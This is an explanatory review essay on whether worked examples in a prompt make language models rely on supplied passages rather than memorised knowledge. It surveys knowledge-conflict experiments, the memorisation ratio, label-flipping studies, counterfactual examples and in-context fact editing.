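# Do examples in a prompt reduce hallucination by making a language model rely on supplied material?

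## What examples, supplied material and memorised knowledge are

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Its developers train it on a very large body of text, which sets its weights, or parameters, the numbers it uses to compute each prediction. A user then gives it a prompt, anything from a single question to hundreds of pages, and the model continues from there. The result is usually fluent and often right, but models also produce statements that are false or that the documents supplied by the user don't support. Researchers call both hallucination.

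Prompt writers try to prevent this partly through what they put in the prompt. They may add a passage that contains the answer or, if the model is to mark students' work, an answer key. They may also add worked examples, each showing an input and the output the writer wants for it. They hope that after seeing a few answers taken from a passage, the model will take its next answer from the passage too, and invent less. Whether this happens is an empirical question that is easy to get wrong, because examples and supplied material are hard to tell apart in practice and "hallucination" has two meanings.

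### Examples without training

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model GPT-3, gives the standard account of prompting with examples. It contrasts this with fine-tuning, in which developers adjust the model's weights on thousands of labelled cases. In few-shot prompting, they leave the weights unchanged and place a few examples, which much of the literature calls "demonstrations", before the new case. One-shot prompting uses a single example, and zero-shot prompting uses only an instruction. GPT-3 typically had room for 10 to 100 examples because its prompt could hold only 2,048 tokens, or word pieces. OpenAI's models can now hold between roughly a hundred thousand and a million tokens, according to the company's current guide, *Prompt engineering*.

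Brown and colleagues called the effect of such examples in-context learning, but the examples do not change the model's weights, θ. The model assigns a probability to each possible output y for a new input x. With no examples, that probability is P(y | x; θ). With k examples, it is P(y | x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, x; θ). Because the examples are only part of the input, they have no effect on a later prompt that leaves them out. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) likewise calls the parameters "frozen", and suggests that we can read in-context learning as a form of pattern completion. Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from the examples or only recognises one from its training.

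Examples can improve a model's accuracy even when it has no passage to rely on. GPT-3 answered TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, without any documents, and its accuracy rose from 64.3% with no examples to 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. A gain in accuracy after examples is therefore not by itself evidence that a model relies more on supplied material.

GPT-3 answered those questions from memorised knowledge, or parametric knowledge, which is what a model can state from its weights without finding it in the prompt. This knowledge tends to be less reliable for obscure subjects. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) tested models of the GPT-3 era on 14,000 questions about subjects such as people, books and places, and used Wikipedia page views to gauge how well known each subject was. On the 4,000 most obscure questions, one of the strongest models then available answered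 19% correctly. Adding a retrieved paragraph to the prompt helped most with obscure subjects. With famous ones, it could lower the accuracy of the larger models, because the paragraph was sometimes misleading and the model would have been right without it.

### A marking prompt taken apart

A marking prompt is useful for showing how the parts of a prompt differ, because it tends to contain all of them. Here is a small invented one for a question worth two marks.

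| Part | Text | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Why does a sealed bag of crisps swell when you carry it up a mountain? | The case in hand |
| Answer key | The air pressure outside falls, so the gas in the bag expands. | Supplied material |
| Rubric | One mark for lower pressure outside. One mark for the gas inside expanding. | Supplied material |
| Graded example | "The air is thinner up there, so the gas in the bag takes up more room." 2 marks. | Example and supplied material |
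| Graded example | "It is colder at the top, so the bag puffs up." 0 marks. | Example and supplied material |
| New answer | "Mountain air is thinner." | The case in hand |

The answer key and the rubric are supplied material because they are text the model is meant to use for this case. The two graded answers are examples because each pairs an input with the output a human gave it. They show that the task is to read an answer and return a number from 0 to 2. Graded answers from a history exam would show that just as well.

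But these two graded examples also show how to mark this particular question. Neither the key nor the rubric specifies whether "thinner air" is acceptable for "lower pressure". The first example settles this, and the new answer should get one mark as a result. The second shows that repeating that the bag swells earns no marks. A graded example on the same question is therefore partly an example and partly supplied material. If a model marks better when given such examples, it may be following the key more closely, or it may simply have more information to use.

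Prompts in actual use have the same structure. Poličar, Curk and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models*, describe a prompt from a bioinformatics course at the University of Ljubljana that contains the question, the correct answer, a rubric that attaches points to each criterion, and up to ten answers to the same exercise that teaching assistants had graded. One method in *Language Models are Few-Shot Graders* (2025) selects the graded answers most similar to the one being marked, which are presumably also the most likely to contain a ruling that decides its mark. The prompt in *Ensemble ToT of LLMs and Its Application to Automatic Grading System* (2025) also includes similar scored answers, but only as a guide to how markers have judged, with a note that they are not "for direct comparison or labeling". OpenAI lists "Examples" and "Context" as separate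 parts of a prompt. That division works well enough for a classifier of product reviews but not for marking, where a graded answer can be both an example and a source of the ruling the model needs.

### False and unsupported

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. Summarisation researchers still defined it relative to the source. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) counts any part of a summary that the source document does not support as a hallucination. Once people began asking models questions without supplying a document, they increasingly used the word to mean a false statement.

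An output can be unsupported and true. Maynez and colleagues give the case of a news article about the contest for mayor of London, which never mentions the year. One model's summary placed the election in 2016. That is correct, and it is not in the article. (Such lucky additions were rare at the time: more than 90% of what the models they studied brought in from outside the article was wrong.)

An output can also be false but fully supported. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) altered a passage about the First World War so that the United States declared war on Taiwan instead of Germany. A model that reads the altered passage and answers "Taiwan" is wrong about history, but its answer is faithful in the sense that it agrees with the supplied material.

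*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) defines the two senses formally, using a reference text R and an answer split into separate claims. Under the faithfulness criterion, the answer is a hallucination if R fails to support at least one claim. Under the factual criterion, it is a hallucination if at least one claim contradicts R or is specific, checkable and untrue. The choice of criterion greatly affects how many answers are flagged. A human annotator labelled 900 answers for factual errors, and several models then labelled the same answers under differently worded prompts. GPT-5.4 flagged 381 answers that the annotator had passed when given the faithfulness wording, and 76 when given the factual wording. For Claude Opus 4.7 the counts were 84 and 54, so models also differ in how literally they apply the faithfulness wording.

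The factual criterion treats any contradiction of R as an error, which is harmless as long as R is true. For the altered passage about Taiwan, however, both answers count as errors, "Taiwan" because it is false and "Germany" because it contradicts the text. Liu and colleagues would say that the evaluator must first decide which source counts as the truth. In their example, a passage gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, and the model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no address. A summarisation researcher might call that reply a hallucination, while a researcher on general question answering might not.

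One model can also be better than another at one of these abilities and worse at the other. Google's FACTS suite, introduced in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), includes one test of whether long answers stay within a given document and another of factual recall from memory. In December 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2 on the document test and 57.1 on recall, while Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62.1 and 30.6. A claim that some technique "reduces hallucination" is hard to assess until we know which ability it is about.

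### Making the passage and the memory disagree

If the passage about the war is unaltered and the model answers "Germany", it may have taken the answer from the passage, or it may equally have ignored the passage and given the answer it memorised in training. We cannot tell which from the output. We can tell from an answer that the model relied on supplied material only when that material and the memorised knowledge lead to different answers. Longpre and colleagues call this situation a knowledge conflict.

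They build conflicts at scale by swapping entities. Software picks out questions whose answer is a named person, place or organisation, a date, or a number. It then replaces every occurrence of that answer in the passage with something else, which becomes the new correct answer. Different replacements allow different tests. In a passage where Saint Peter guards the gates of heaven, they can replace him with another person from the same set of questions (Mary Quant), a person chosen for their level of fame (John Wayne), or an entity of the wrong type (the United Nations). Replacing him with "Simon Peter" serves as a control, because it changes the wording but not the answer.

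The method assumes that the model memorised the original answer. Longpre and colleagues kept only the questions that their model answered correctly from the unaltered passage, which is a weak check because the model could have read the answer there. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, removed the passage and kept only the questions that the model still got right. This stricter check matters because a model that never memorised the answer can appear to be relying on the prompt. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, found that some small models almost never gave a book's real author when the prompt named a different one, but several of those models could not name a single author correctly when asked plainly.

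Swapping also leaves the new name in sentences written for the old one, and *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) argues that models can detect the poor fit. If so, a model that sticks to its memorised answer may be reacting to an implausible passage rather than ignoring it. Longpre and colleagues' own check gives this some support. They judged the replacement fluent in 84% of passages with a same-type swap from the question set, compared with 98% for the originals.

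The same method works with an answer key. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct keys with wrong ones, so that a model marking by the key would give different verdicts from one marking from memory. They then measured how much accuracy the marking models lost.

### The memorisation ratio

With a set of conflicts in hand, Longpre and colleagues sort the answers into three groups and summarise two of them in a single number, the memorisation ratio:

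M = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Here p_o is the share of answers that give the original, memorised fact, and p_s is the share that give the substitute from the supplied material. A ratio of 0 means that all the answers giving one of these two gave the substitute, and a ratio of 1 means that they all gave the memorised fact.

In an invented example, a model answers 100 questions with altered passages. Sixty answers follow the passage, 30 follow memory and 10 do neither. The ratio is 30 / (30 + 60), or 33%. It leaves out the 10 other answers, so a second model that followed the passage 6 times, memory 3 times and neither 91 times would also score 33%, even though it would be too unreliable to use.

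The ratio leaves out answers that match neither the passage nor the model's memorised answer, which is a real problem. Longpre and colleagues tested models that can only answer by copying a span from the passage, and these models' ratios were close to zero, as expected. Yet in at least 15% of cases they copied the wrong span, on questions they had answered correctly before the swap. With models that write freely, the omitted answers include inventions. One altered passage gave "Chile" as the meaning of "El Pollo Loco". The memorised answer was "The Crazy Chicken", but the model wrote "the oiled bird", which is a hallucination in both senses. The omitted answers also include abstentions, where the model declines to answer from the passage, so the measure does not distinguish a careful refusal from a fabrication.

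How answers are matched also matters. Longpre and colleagues required an exact match, so "the astros" did not count as "the Houston Astros". Zhou and colleagues count any answer that contains the name. This is more forgiving, but a reply that gives the passage's answer and then corrects it would count as both an answer from the passage and an answer from memory. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out that the ratio cannot separate one kind of behaviour from another when the model never knew the fact.

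Finally, the ratio depends on the prompt as well as the model. Fouilhé and colleagues kept the models and the contradicting statements fixed, changed only the phrasing of the question, and saw the share of memorised answers move by as much as 95 percentage points. A comparison of prompts with and without examples therefore has to keep the wording of the question constant, or it may measure the effect of the wording instead of the effect of the examples.

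## Three views of what examples do to a model's answers

Researchers disagree about what a model gets from worked examples. Some think that examples of answering from a passage teach it to answer from passages (the teaching view). Others think that examples mostly help it identify the task, which it then performs as it learned to in training (the recognition view). Others doubt that examples add much once the model has good material and a clear instruction (the redundancy view). Few researchers hold any of these views without qualification, and much of the evidence comes from experiments designed to answer a different question.

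### The teaching view

Developers used to train models specifically to use retrieved documents. Lazaridou, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2022), in *Internet-augmented language models through few-shot prompting for open-domain question answering*, proposed that a model could "learn to condition" on evidence from the prompt alone. They gave Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, 15 examples that each contained a piece of evidence, a question and an answer, followed by a paragraph from a Google search and the new question. Gopher answered 32.7% of one set of factual questions correctly, compared with 25.8% without evidence, and 89.4% of its answers appeared in the evidence.

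This states the teaching view clearly but doesn't test it. The prompt without evidence also had 15 examples, each with only a question and an answer. The prompts differed in whether they contained evidence, so the evidence alone may explain the seven-point gain. A test would need another prompt with the evidence and no examples. Popular advice tends to skip this comparison. Gadesha, in *What is few shot prompting?*, an explainer for IBM, writes that the technique "strengthens dialog models by integrating external information sources", though a system can supply those sources without any examples.

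Better evidence comes from models that read images. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, edited pictures to contradict what a model would expect, producing a three-legged peacock and a diamond-shaped stop sign. Models often say the peacock has two legs. The picture is the supplied material, and the usual number of legs is the memorised knowledge. With 16 examples, the largest model, Qwen3-VL 235B, gained 27.2 percentage points on altered pictures and 2.9 on ordinary ones. The 32-billion-parameter version gained 15.1 points on altered pictures and lost 1.6 on ordinary ones.

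Wang and colleagues argue that if examples taught only the answer format, both kinds of picture should have gained about equally. Accuracy on ordinary pictures was already near its maximum, so it had little room to rise. But this doesn't rescue the format explanation, because a model that gets nearly every ordinary picture right already knows how to answer. Their own explanation treats each answer as a mixture of strategies:

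P(A | I, Q, D) = Σₛ P(A | I, Q, s) · P(s | I, Q, D)

A is the answer, I is the image, Q is the question and D is the set of examples. Each s is a way of answering, such as recalling how many legs a peacock has or counting the legs in the picture. The examples change the last factor, the weight on each strategy. They seem unable to give the model a strategy it lacks, since examples did not reliably improve performance when the task was to count 8 to 16 plain shapes.

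The gains were smaller and less selective in models with 4 or 8 billion parameters. The example sets mixed altered and ordinary pictures wherever possible. Unlike an ordinary example, a picture of a five-legged dog with the answer "five" shows the model that a picture can conflict with what it has learned. So the experiment supports the teaching view for examples that include conflicts, but doesn't establish what ordinary examples do. Zhou and colleagues, working with text, found ordinary examples less effective than counterfactual ones and sometimes worse than no examples.

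### The recognition view

If models learn from the answers in examples, wrong answers in the examples should make the models' own answers worse. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested this on six models, from 774 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, each with two methods of scoring answers. They used 26 sets of classification and multiple-choice questions, though they tested the largest models on only six of these. The models answered with no examples, with 16 correctly labelled examples, and with 16 examples whose labels were picked at random from the permitted ones, so a glowing film review might be labelled "negative".

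Correct examples generally beat none. Random labels then cost between 0 and 5 points compared with correct ones, with an average of 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. Other features of the examples mattered more:

- Replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences cost 3 to 16 points in most set-ups.
- Replacing the labels with random English words cost 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label directly.
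- Removing the pairing of inputs with labels left models about as badly off as they were with no examples, or worse.

Min and colleagues conclude that examples help a model locate a task it learned in training, and that the model "may ignore the task defined by the demonstrations". *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?* (2024) likewise attributes most of the gain to keeping answers within the permitted labels and in the expected form, and little to distinguishing cases better. Both findings count against the teaching view. A few questions with short factual answers might lead a model to treat the prompt as a quiz and answer from memory, as people do.

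Random labels are a weak test of learning, however, because they contain no rule to learn. Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, instead flipped the labels, marking positive examples negative and negative ones positive. They scored answers against the true labels, so accuracy well below 50% meant that a model was following the examples against its training. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%; reversing every answer would have taken it to about 10%. Small models barely changed their answers, and the original GPT-3 fell only to the level of guessing.

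Training a model to follow instructions made its answers harder to flip. The accuracy of Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%, but the instruction-trained versions never fell below chance. Those versions are closer to the models people now use.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) separate two abilities that these experiments mix in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*. In task recognition, a model uses the inputs and labels but ignores which label goes with which input, while in task learning it picks up a new rule from the pairs. To measure task learning, they replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, whose meaning a model could work out only from the pairs. Performance from task recognition alone stayed roughly flat with larger models and more examples, while task learning improved with both. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 did as well with arbitrary numbers as with correct, meaningful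 labels.

Yet the same GPT-3 failed to follow flipped labels in Wei and colleagues' experiments. A model can apparently learn a rule that doesn't contradict its training and still fail to follow one that does. Following supplied material that conflicts with the model's knowledge is a task of this harder kind.

Results on small recent models are mixed. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct eight examples with flipped labels, and its answers on one set of film reviews matched the flipped label 52.6% of the time, about chance. The paper's headline "override rate" of zero is uninformative because it counts only answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which no answer can do. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) scored answers against the flipped labels and found that all the models it tested,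 some with little more than a billion parameters, learned the flipped task.

Examples more strongly affect the range of answers a model gives. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, reproduced the random-label result and then gave every example the same label, which was the opposite of the right answer. Accuracy dropped to 12% or less in six models of up to 8 billion parameters, none of them trained to follow instructions. When the labels were various nonsense words, the models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those words and under 0.2% on the correct answer.

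All these experiments used fixed labels, but answering from a passage usually requires writing free text. Min and colleagues expected their result to extend to free writing, but Ye, Hwang and colleagues (2024) give a reason to doubt this in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Task-Agnostic Prefix Prompt for Instruction Following*. They gave GPT-3 examples that paired random inputs with outputs from the task at hand, and compared these with intact examples from unrelated tasks. The mismatched pairs did better on classification (43.67 against 36.83) but far worse on generation (24.98 against 51.93). The link between input and output may therefore matter more when a model answers from a passage than it did in Min and colleagues' experiments.

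### The redundancy view

Most experiments on conflicts between a supplied passage and a model's memory use a false passage. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2024) instead used real documents containing the right answers to questions that a model had got wrong from memory. The prompt had a short instruction to use the passage and no examples. Across six sets of questions, Mixtral-8x7B repeated its wrong memorised answer in only 2.2% of cases on average, and Llama2-7B in 1.6%. If models repeat memorised answers this rarely without examples, there is little left for examples to fix.

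Kortukov and colleagues then added eight examples to Mixtral's prompt. Its average share of correct answers rose from 77.4% to 81.3%, but the share of retained wrong answers also rose, from 2.2% to about 3.5%. Examples improved accuracy without any sign of more reliance on the passage. The gain likely came from better formatting. The researchers had manually checked 100 of Mixtral's other wrong answers from the run without examples. The format was wrong in 42 of them, and only 4 gave an answer that was absent from the passage.

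The rise in retained answers may be partly an artefact. An answer counted as retained only if it matched the memorised one exactly, and the researchers had used examples to collect the memorised answers. Adding examples to the second prompt could therefore make the wording match more often.

Fine-tuning raised Llama2-7B's average share of correct answers from 77% to 86%, while two to five examples raised it only to 78%. Developers can also train a model specifically to follow supplied material. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (2025) describes practice questions with deliberately false passages, which a model cannot answer correctly from memory. *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models* (2024) found that models hallucinated less when the prompt contained more material, although their answers always included some memorised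 knowledge.

Evidence from other tasks gives the redundancy view some support. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that strong models generally solved mathematics problems about as well without examples, but those problems don't include a passage that the model could ignore. *TransMode-LLM* (2026), which tested predictions of how people travel, found that examples helped in most but not all cases. It compared zero-shot prompting with the best result from several numbers of examples, which biases the comparison in favor of examples.

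*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that clear instructions work well for familiar tasks but can fail on new formats and specialised labelling schemes. A school's marking scheme could easily be one of these.

### Four routes to a lower hallucination count

Suppose someone adds examples to a prompt and half as many answers contain unsupported claims. This could happen in at least four ways, and only a shift from memory to the supplied material would confirm the teaching view.

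To isolate that shift, an experimenter could take questions that the model answers correctly from memory, change the answers in the passages, and compare prompts with and without examples. The examples should come from other topics, and the question wording and answer format should stay the same. The experimenter should separately count answers from the passage, answers from memory and all other answers. The experimenter could also test a prompt that keeps the examples' questions and answers but swaps their passages, so that the answers no longer match the passages. If the model does better with the intact examples than with the swapped ones, it has learned something from the link between passage and answer. The prompt without examples is still necessary, because the swapped examples might teach the model to ignore passages.

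Examples may also make answers shorter or better formatted. Under the faithfulness criterion of Valjakka and colleagues, one unsupported claim makes the whole answer a hallucination. If each claim independently has a 5% chance of being unsupported, an answer with n claims contains at least one such claim with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 40% for ten claims and 10% for two. Examples that shorten answers from ten claims to two could therefore cut the number of answers counted as hallucinations by three-quarters without making any claim more reliable. Format can also change this number. *ZeroTuning* (2025) notes that models sometimes answered "neutral" when the only options were "positive" and "negative", and that examples helped them keep to the options. An experiment could produce the shorter format without examples, using an instruction or software that restricts the output, and check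 whether the number of hallucinations falls as much. Counting errors per claim would show whether the claims themselves had improved.

Examples that end in "I don't know" can also reduce hallucination by showing the model that this reply is acceptable, since a model that answers fewer questions has fewer chances to make things up. To test this, an experimenter could compare two sets of examples that differ only in whether some end in "I don't know", using both answerable and unanswerable questions. The results should include how many answerable questions the model declines, because a model that declined every question would have no hallucinations.

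The examples may also contain facts that the model needs. In the marking prompt about the bag of crisps, a graded answer showed whether "thinner air" earned the mark. Researchers can isolate this effect by replacing the examples with plain statements of their facts in the supplied material. If the model does equally well, the facts explain the gain.

Ye and colleagues raised GPT-3's average score on 12 tasks from 29.66 to 44.24 by using eight fixed examples from unrelated tasks. Replacing the inputs in such examples with random sentences did little harm in most models. They suspect that the examples make a model concentrate on the instruction. That would be a more general way of using the prompt, but they measured how well models followed instructions and did not test faithfulness to a passage.

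### Where the views make different predictions

| Point at issue | Teaching view | Recognition view | Redundancy view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples that agree with memory or contradict it | Both increase reliance on the passage | Examples that agree with memory may prompt recall | Neither adds much to a good passage and instruction |
| Material that lacks the answer | The model looks for support, finds none and abstains | The model copies the pattern of the examples, and answers if they all did | Permission in the instruction is enough |
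| Changes inside the model | The passage has more influence on the answer | The task and format become clearer, but the passage gains no influence | Examples change little once the instruction is clear |
| Marking with an answer key | Examples make the model follow the key, even a wrong one | Examples convey the scale, and the model may still mark from memory | Training and the instruction decide whether it follows the key |
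| Graded examples and rubrics | Graded examples improve the use of the rubric | Graded examples mainly set the range of marks | A clear rubric does as well alone |
| Instructions in place of examples | Instructions leave out part of the lesson | Either can identify the task | Instructions do as well |
| Material that is wrong or misleading | Examples add errors by increasing reliance | Examples add few errors, and recall may prevent some | Errors depend on the material, with or without examples |

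## Examples that agree with memory and examples that contradict it

Prompt writers usually take their examples from real cases, so the passages in them are true. These are factual examples. One might have a passage about France, a question about the country's capital, and the answer "Paris". The writer means to show the model how to answer from a passage, but someone could also answer "Paris" from general knowledge. In a counterfactual example, the passage might name Lyon as the capital and the answer would be "Lyon", which only someone who had read the passage would give.

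If examples teach a model where to find its answers, counterfactual examples should teach it much better than factual ones. Zhou and colleagues found that counterfactual examples made the model rely on the passage far more and factual examples made it rely on the passage less, which is a bigger difference than expected.

### The two kinds compared

Zhou and colleagues tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI released in late 2022. They used Natural Questions, a collection of Google search queries paired with Wikipedia passages, and altered the passages by Longpre and colleagues' method. They checked whether the model had memorised the true answers and kept the 2,773 questions where it had. The model answered with no examples, with factual examples, and with counterfactual examples. Software chose up to 16 examples for each question by their similarity to it.

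The memorisation ratio was 35.2% with a plain prompt and no examples. It rose to 53.3% with factual examples, so the model gave the memorised answer slightly more often than the passage's answer. It fell to 7.0% with counterfactual examples.

Factual examples raised the share of exact matches, answers that consist of the passage's answer and nothing else, from 6.2% to 35.1%. This was mostly because the examples taught the model to reply with just a name. They also made that name more likely to come from memory, so it would be wrong to conclude from the exact-match rate alone that they made the model more likely to answer from the passage.

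The change of format may also have distorted the memorisation ratio, but it can't plausibly explain the whole rise from 35.2% to 53.3%. Under Zhou and colleagues' lenient matching, a long answer can count as both memorised and taken from the passage, while a short one has to be one or the other. For this alone to produce the rise, about 96% of the original answers that contained the memorised name would have had to contain the passage's name too, and the shorter answers would have had to keep the memorised name every time.

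The problem is more serious with models that give wordier answers. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthy Alignment of Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, tested GPT-4 on altered passages with no examples in the prompt. The passage's answer appeared in 77% to 90% of its outputs, depending on the prompt, yet they report memorisation ratios of 76% to 84%. They looked at the outputs and found that GPT-4 was giving the passage's answer and then adding what it had memorised.

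Those figures don't fit the usual formula for the ratio. If the passage's answer appears in 90% of outputs, the ratio can't exceed 53%, even if every output also contains the memorised answer. Zhang and colleagues presumably counted answers with both names as memorised, or calculated the two figures on different questions. Either way, examples with short answers would probably lower GPT-4's ratio just by discouraging it from adding the memorised answer, and an experimenter could easily mistake this for greater reliance on the passage.

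### Wording, other tasks and true passages

Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison with five prompt templates, which present the same passage and question in different ways.

| Template | How it presents the passage and the question |
|---|---|
| Base | The passage, then the question |
| Attributed | The passage, then the question with a request to answer it from the given text |
| Instruction | An instruction to read the information and answer, then the passage and the question |
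| Opinion | The passage as something that "Bob" said, then the question of what is true in Bob's opinion |
| Opinion and instruction | The instruction, then the opinion wording |

The opinion wording turns a question about the world into a question about what Bob said. The model's memorised fact is no longer a correct answer, because Bob said something else. Counterfactual examples combined with the last template gave the lowest memorisation ratio, 3.0%, less than half their ratio with the base template.

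Examples and wording made less difference in relation extraction, where the model reads a text and identifies how two things in it are related, for instance that a person founded a company.

Zhou and colleagues restored the original passages to test whether counterfactual examples, which contain false statements, do harm when the passage is true. Accuracy did not differ significantly between factual and counterfactual examples, so counterfactual examples don't appear to make answers to ordinary questions less accurate. This is limited reassurance, because the model's memory now agreed with the passage and it could answer correctly from either.

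The same check also helps test another explanation of the main result. After 16 passages with ill-fitting swapped names, a model might learn to answer with whichever name looks out of place instead of reading the passage. The model still coped with the original passages, which contain no such name, and this counts against the simplest version of the explanation. A better test would show the model counterfactual examples with awkward swaps and then question it on false passages that read naturally.

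Zhou and colleagues released the preprint in March 2023 and published the final version that December, with the same figures for text-davinci-003. The published version adds a second model, Meta's Llama-2-7B-chat. With the base template, factual examples lowered its memorisation ratio slightly, from 44.6% to 41.1%, but they raised it with each of the other four templates. Factual examples can therefore reduce reliance on the passage in more than one model, but the wording of the prompt can reverse the effect.

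Kortukov and colleagues, working with real documents, found a hint of the same effect in a larger model, Llama2-70B. Examples raised its accuracy when it had the documents, but on two of the question sets they also made it keep its wrong memorised answer more often.

### Why a true example is weak evidence

A simple calculation shows why the two kinds of example might differ so much. The calculation and its figures are invented, and don't come from Zhou and colleagues. It takes the mixture of strategies that Wang and colleagues proposed for models that read images, and reduces it to two: read the passage, or recall the fact. Suppose the model starts with even odds between them. Each example then shifts the odds according to how well each strategy predicts the example's answer:

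odds after k examples = starting odds × ∏ᵢ [ P(yᵢ | read) / P(yᵢ | recall) ]

Here yᵢ is the answer shown in example i, and the odds are those of reading against recalling.

In a factual example, reading might produce the answer with probability 0.95, since even a careful reader sometimes picks the wrong name, and recall might produce it with probability 0.90, because the fact is well known. One such example multiplies the odds that the model is reading rather than recalling by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. Sixteen multiply them by about 2.4, so a model that started at even odds would still answer from memory about 30% of the time.

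In a counterfactual example, reading again produces the answer with probability 0.95, while recall would produce it only by accident, with probability perhaps 0.01. A single example therefore moves the odds to 95 to 1 in favor of reading.

On this account, the passage in a good example can be true, as long as it contains something the model could not have memorised. An example about a small company's holiday policy would be as informative as one in which Lyon is the capital of France, and it would not put false statements in the prompt. Zhou and colleagues compared only examples with altered facts and examples with well-known ones, so whether true but unfamiliar examples would work as well is an open question.

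However, the calculation gets an important result wrong. It predicts that factual examples will increase reading a little, but in text-davinci-003 they increased recall. The observed ratios correspond to odds in favour of the passage of about 1.8 to 1 with no examples and 0.9 to 1 with factual examples. The odds therefore roughly halved, whereas the calculation predicted that they would more than double.

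We could explain the result by supposing that recall predicts the answers in factual examples slightly better than reading does. If we exchange the two figures, giving recall 0.95 and reading 0.90, sixteen examples multiply the odds by 0.42, close to the observed factor of 0.48. Recall could have this advantage if the facts are so famous that a model recalls them more reliably than it finds them in a long extract from Wikipedia. But we chose the figures to fit a single result, so the agreement is weak evidence.

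The calculation also greatly overstates the effect of counterfactual examples. If one example moves the odds to 95 to 1, sixteen should make recall practically impossible. In the experiment, sixteen examples moved the odds from 1.8 to 1 to about 13 to 1, a factor of seven. Models evidently don't treat each example as independent evidence. A few facts may also be so firmly memorised that no set of examples will override them, which an average over thousands of questions would not show.

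Zhou and colleagues attribute the harm done by factual examples to a bias in the data. Natural Questions is built on Wikipedia and consists mainly of facts about the world, many of which a model can supply without the passage. The examples therefore fit a simpler task, answering general-knowledge questions, and the model may do that instead of answering from the passage. If they are right, factual examples about obscure subjects should do less harm than those about famous ones, which would be easy to test.

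Their explanation is close to the recognition view, and the effect of factual examples fits that view. The drop from 35.2% to 7.0% with counterfactual examples is much harder to explain that way, because the model is unlikely to have practised answering from false passages in training. The drop suggests that the model learned something from how the answers in the examples related to their passages. The teaching view therefore seems right about text-davinci-003, but only for examples that the model could not have answered from memory.

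### Teaching a model when a new fact applies

A model shouldn't always use the supplied material either, because the material may be about something else. In *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2023) studied both whether a model uses a supplied fact when it is relevant and whether it ignores the fact when it is not. They wanted to replace a fact that a model had memorised, which is called knowledge editing. Other researchers did this by changing the model's weights. Zheng and colleagues instead put the new fact in the prompt, along with examples of how to use it.

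Each example contains a new fact, a question or an unfinished sentence, and the right response. In one set, the new fact is that the musician Sylvano Bussotti plays jazz, when the true record has opera. There are three kinds of example:

- A copy example asks about the fact in the same words, and the response is "jazz".
- An update example asks about it in different words, and the response is still "jazz".
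- A retain example asks about someone else, the violinist Fritz Kreisler, and the response is the original one, "violin".

Copy and update examples resemble the counterfactual examples of Zhou and colleagues. A retain example shows the model a case where it should ignore the supplied fact and answer from memory. The full prompt had 4 copy, 12 update and 16 retain examples. Software again picked examples similar to the fact at hand.

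The test used 2,000 altered facts. In one, the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux changes from French to English. A successfully edited model should rate "English" as more likely than "French" when asked about Darrieux, however the question is worded, but should still rate "French" as more likely when asked about Montesquieu. Most of the experiments used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters.

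| Prompt given to GPT-J | Prefers the new fact, same wording (%) | Prefers the new fact, reworded (%) | Keeps the true fact for other subjects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new fact | 16.2 | 15.9 | 83.2 |
| New fact, no examples | 99.7 | 91.0 | 37.9 |
| New fact, 32 examples | 100 | 95.2 | 77.0 |
| The same, without copy examples | 100 | 96.9 | 73.9 |
| The same, without update examples | 100 | 73.8 | 83.4 |
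| The same, without retain examples | 100 | 99.8 | 11.5 |

Without any examples, a single sentence stating the new fact overrode the model's memory almost every time. This strongly supports the redundancy view, since examples could add almost nothing when the question repeated the wording of the fact. Examples did strengthen the model's preference for the new answer. On reworded questions, they increased the average gap between the probabilities of the new and old answers from 32.9 to 64.5 percentage points.

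But the main problem with the prompt without examples was that GPT-J applied the new fact too widely. When told that Darrieux's mother tongue was English, it tended to prefer "English" for Montesquieu as well. Adding examples largely corrected this, and worked even better in OPT, a Meta model with 175 billion parameters, where the share of other facts left unchanged rose from 32.3% to 85.1%.

The retain examples were responsible. Without them, the share in GPT-J fell to 11.5%, much worse than with no examples. Every remaining example had the new fact as its answer, which seems to have led the model to give that answer to every question. Without the update examples, the model preserved other facts better but applied the new one less often to reworded questions.

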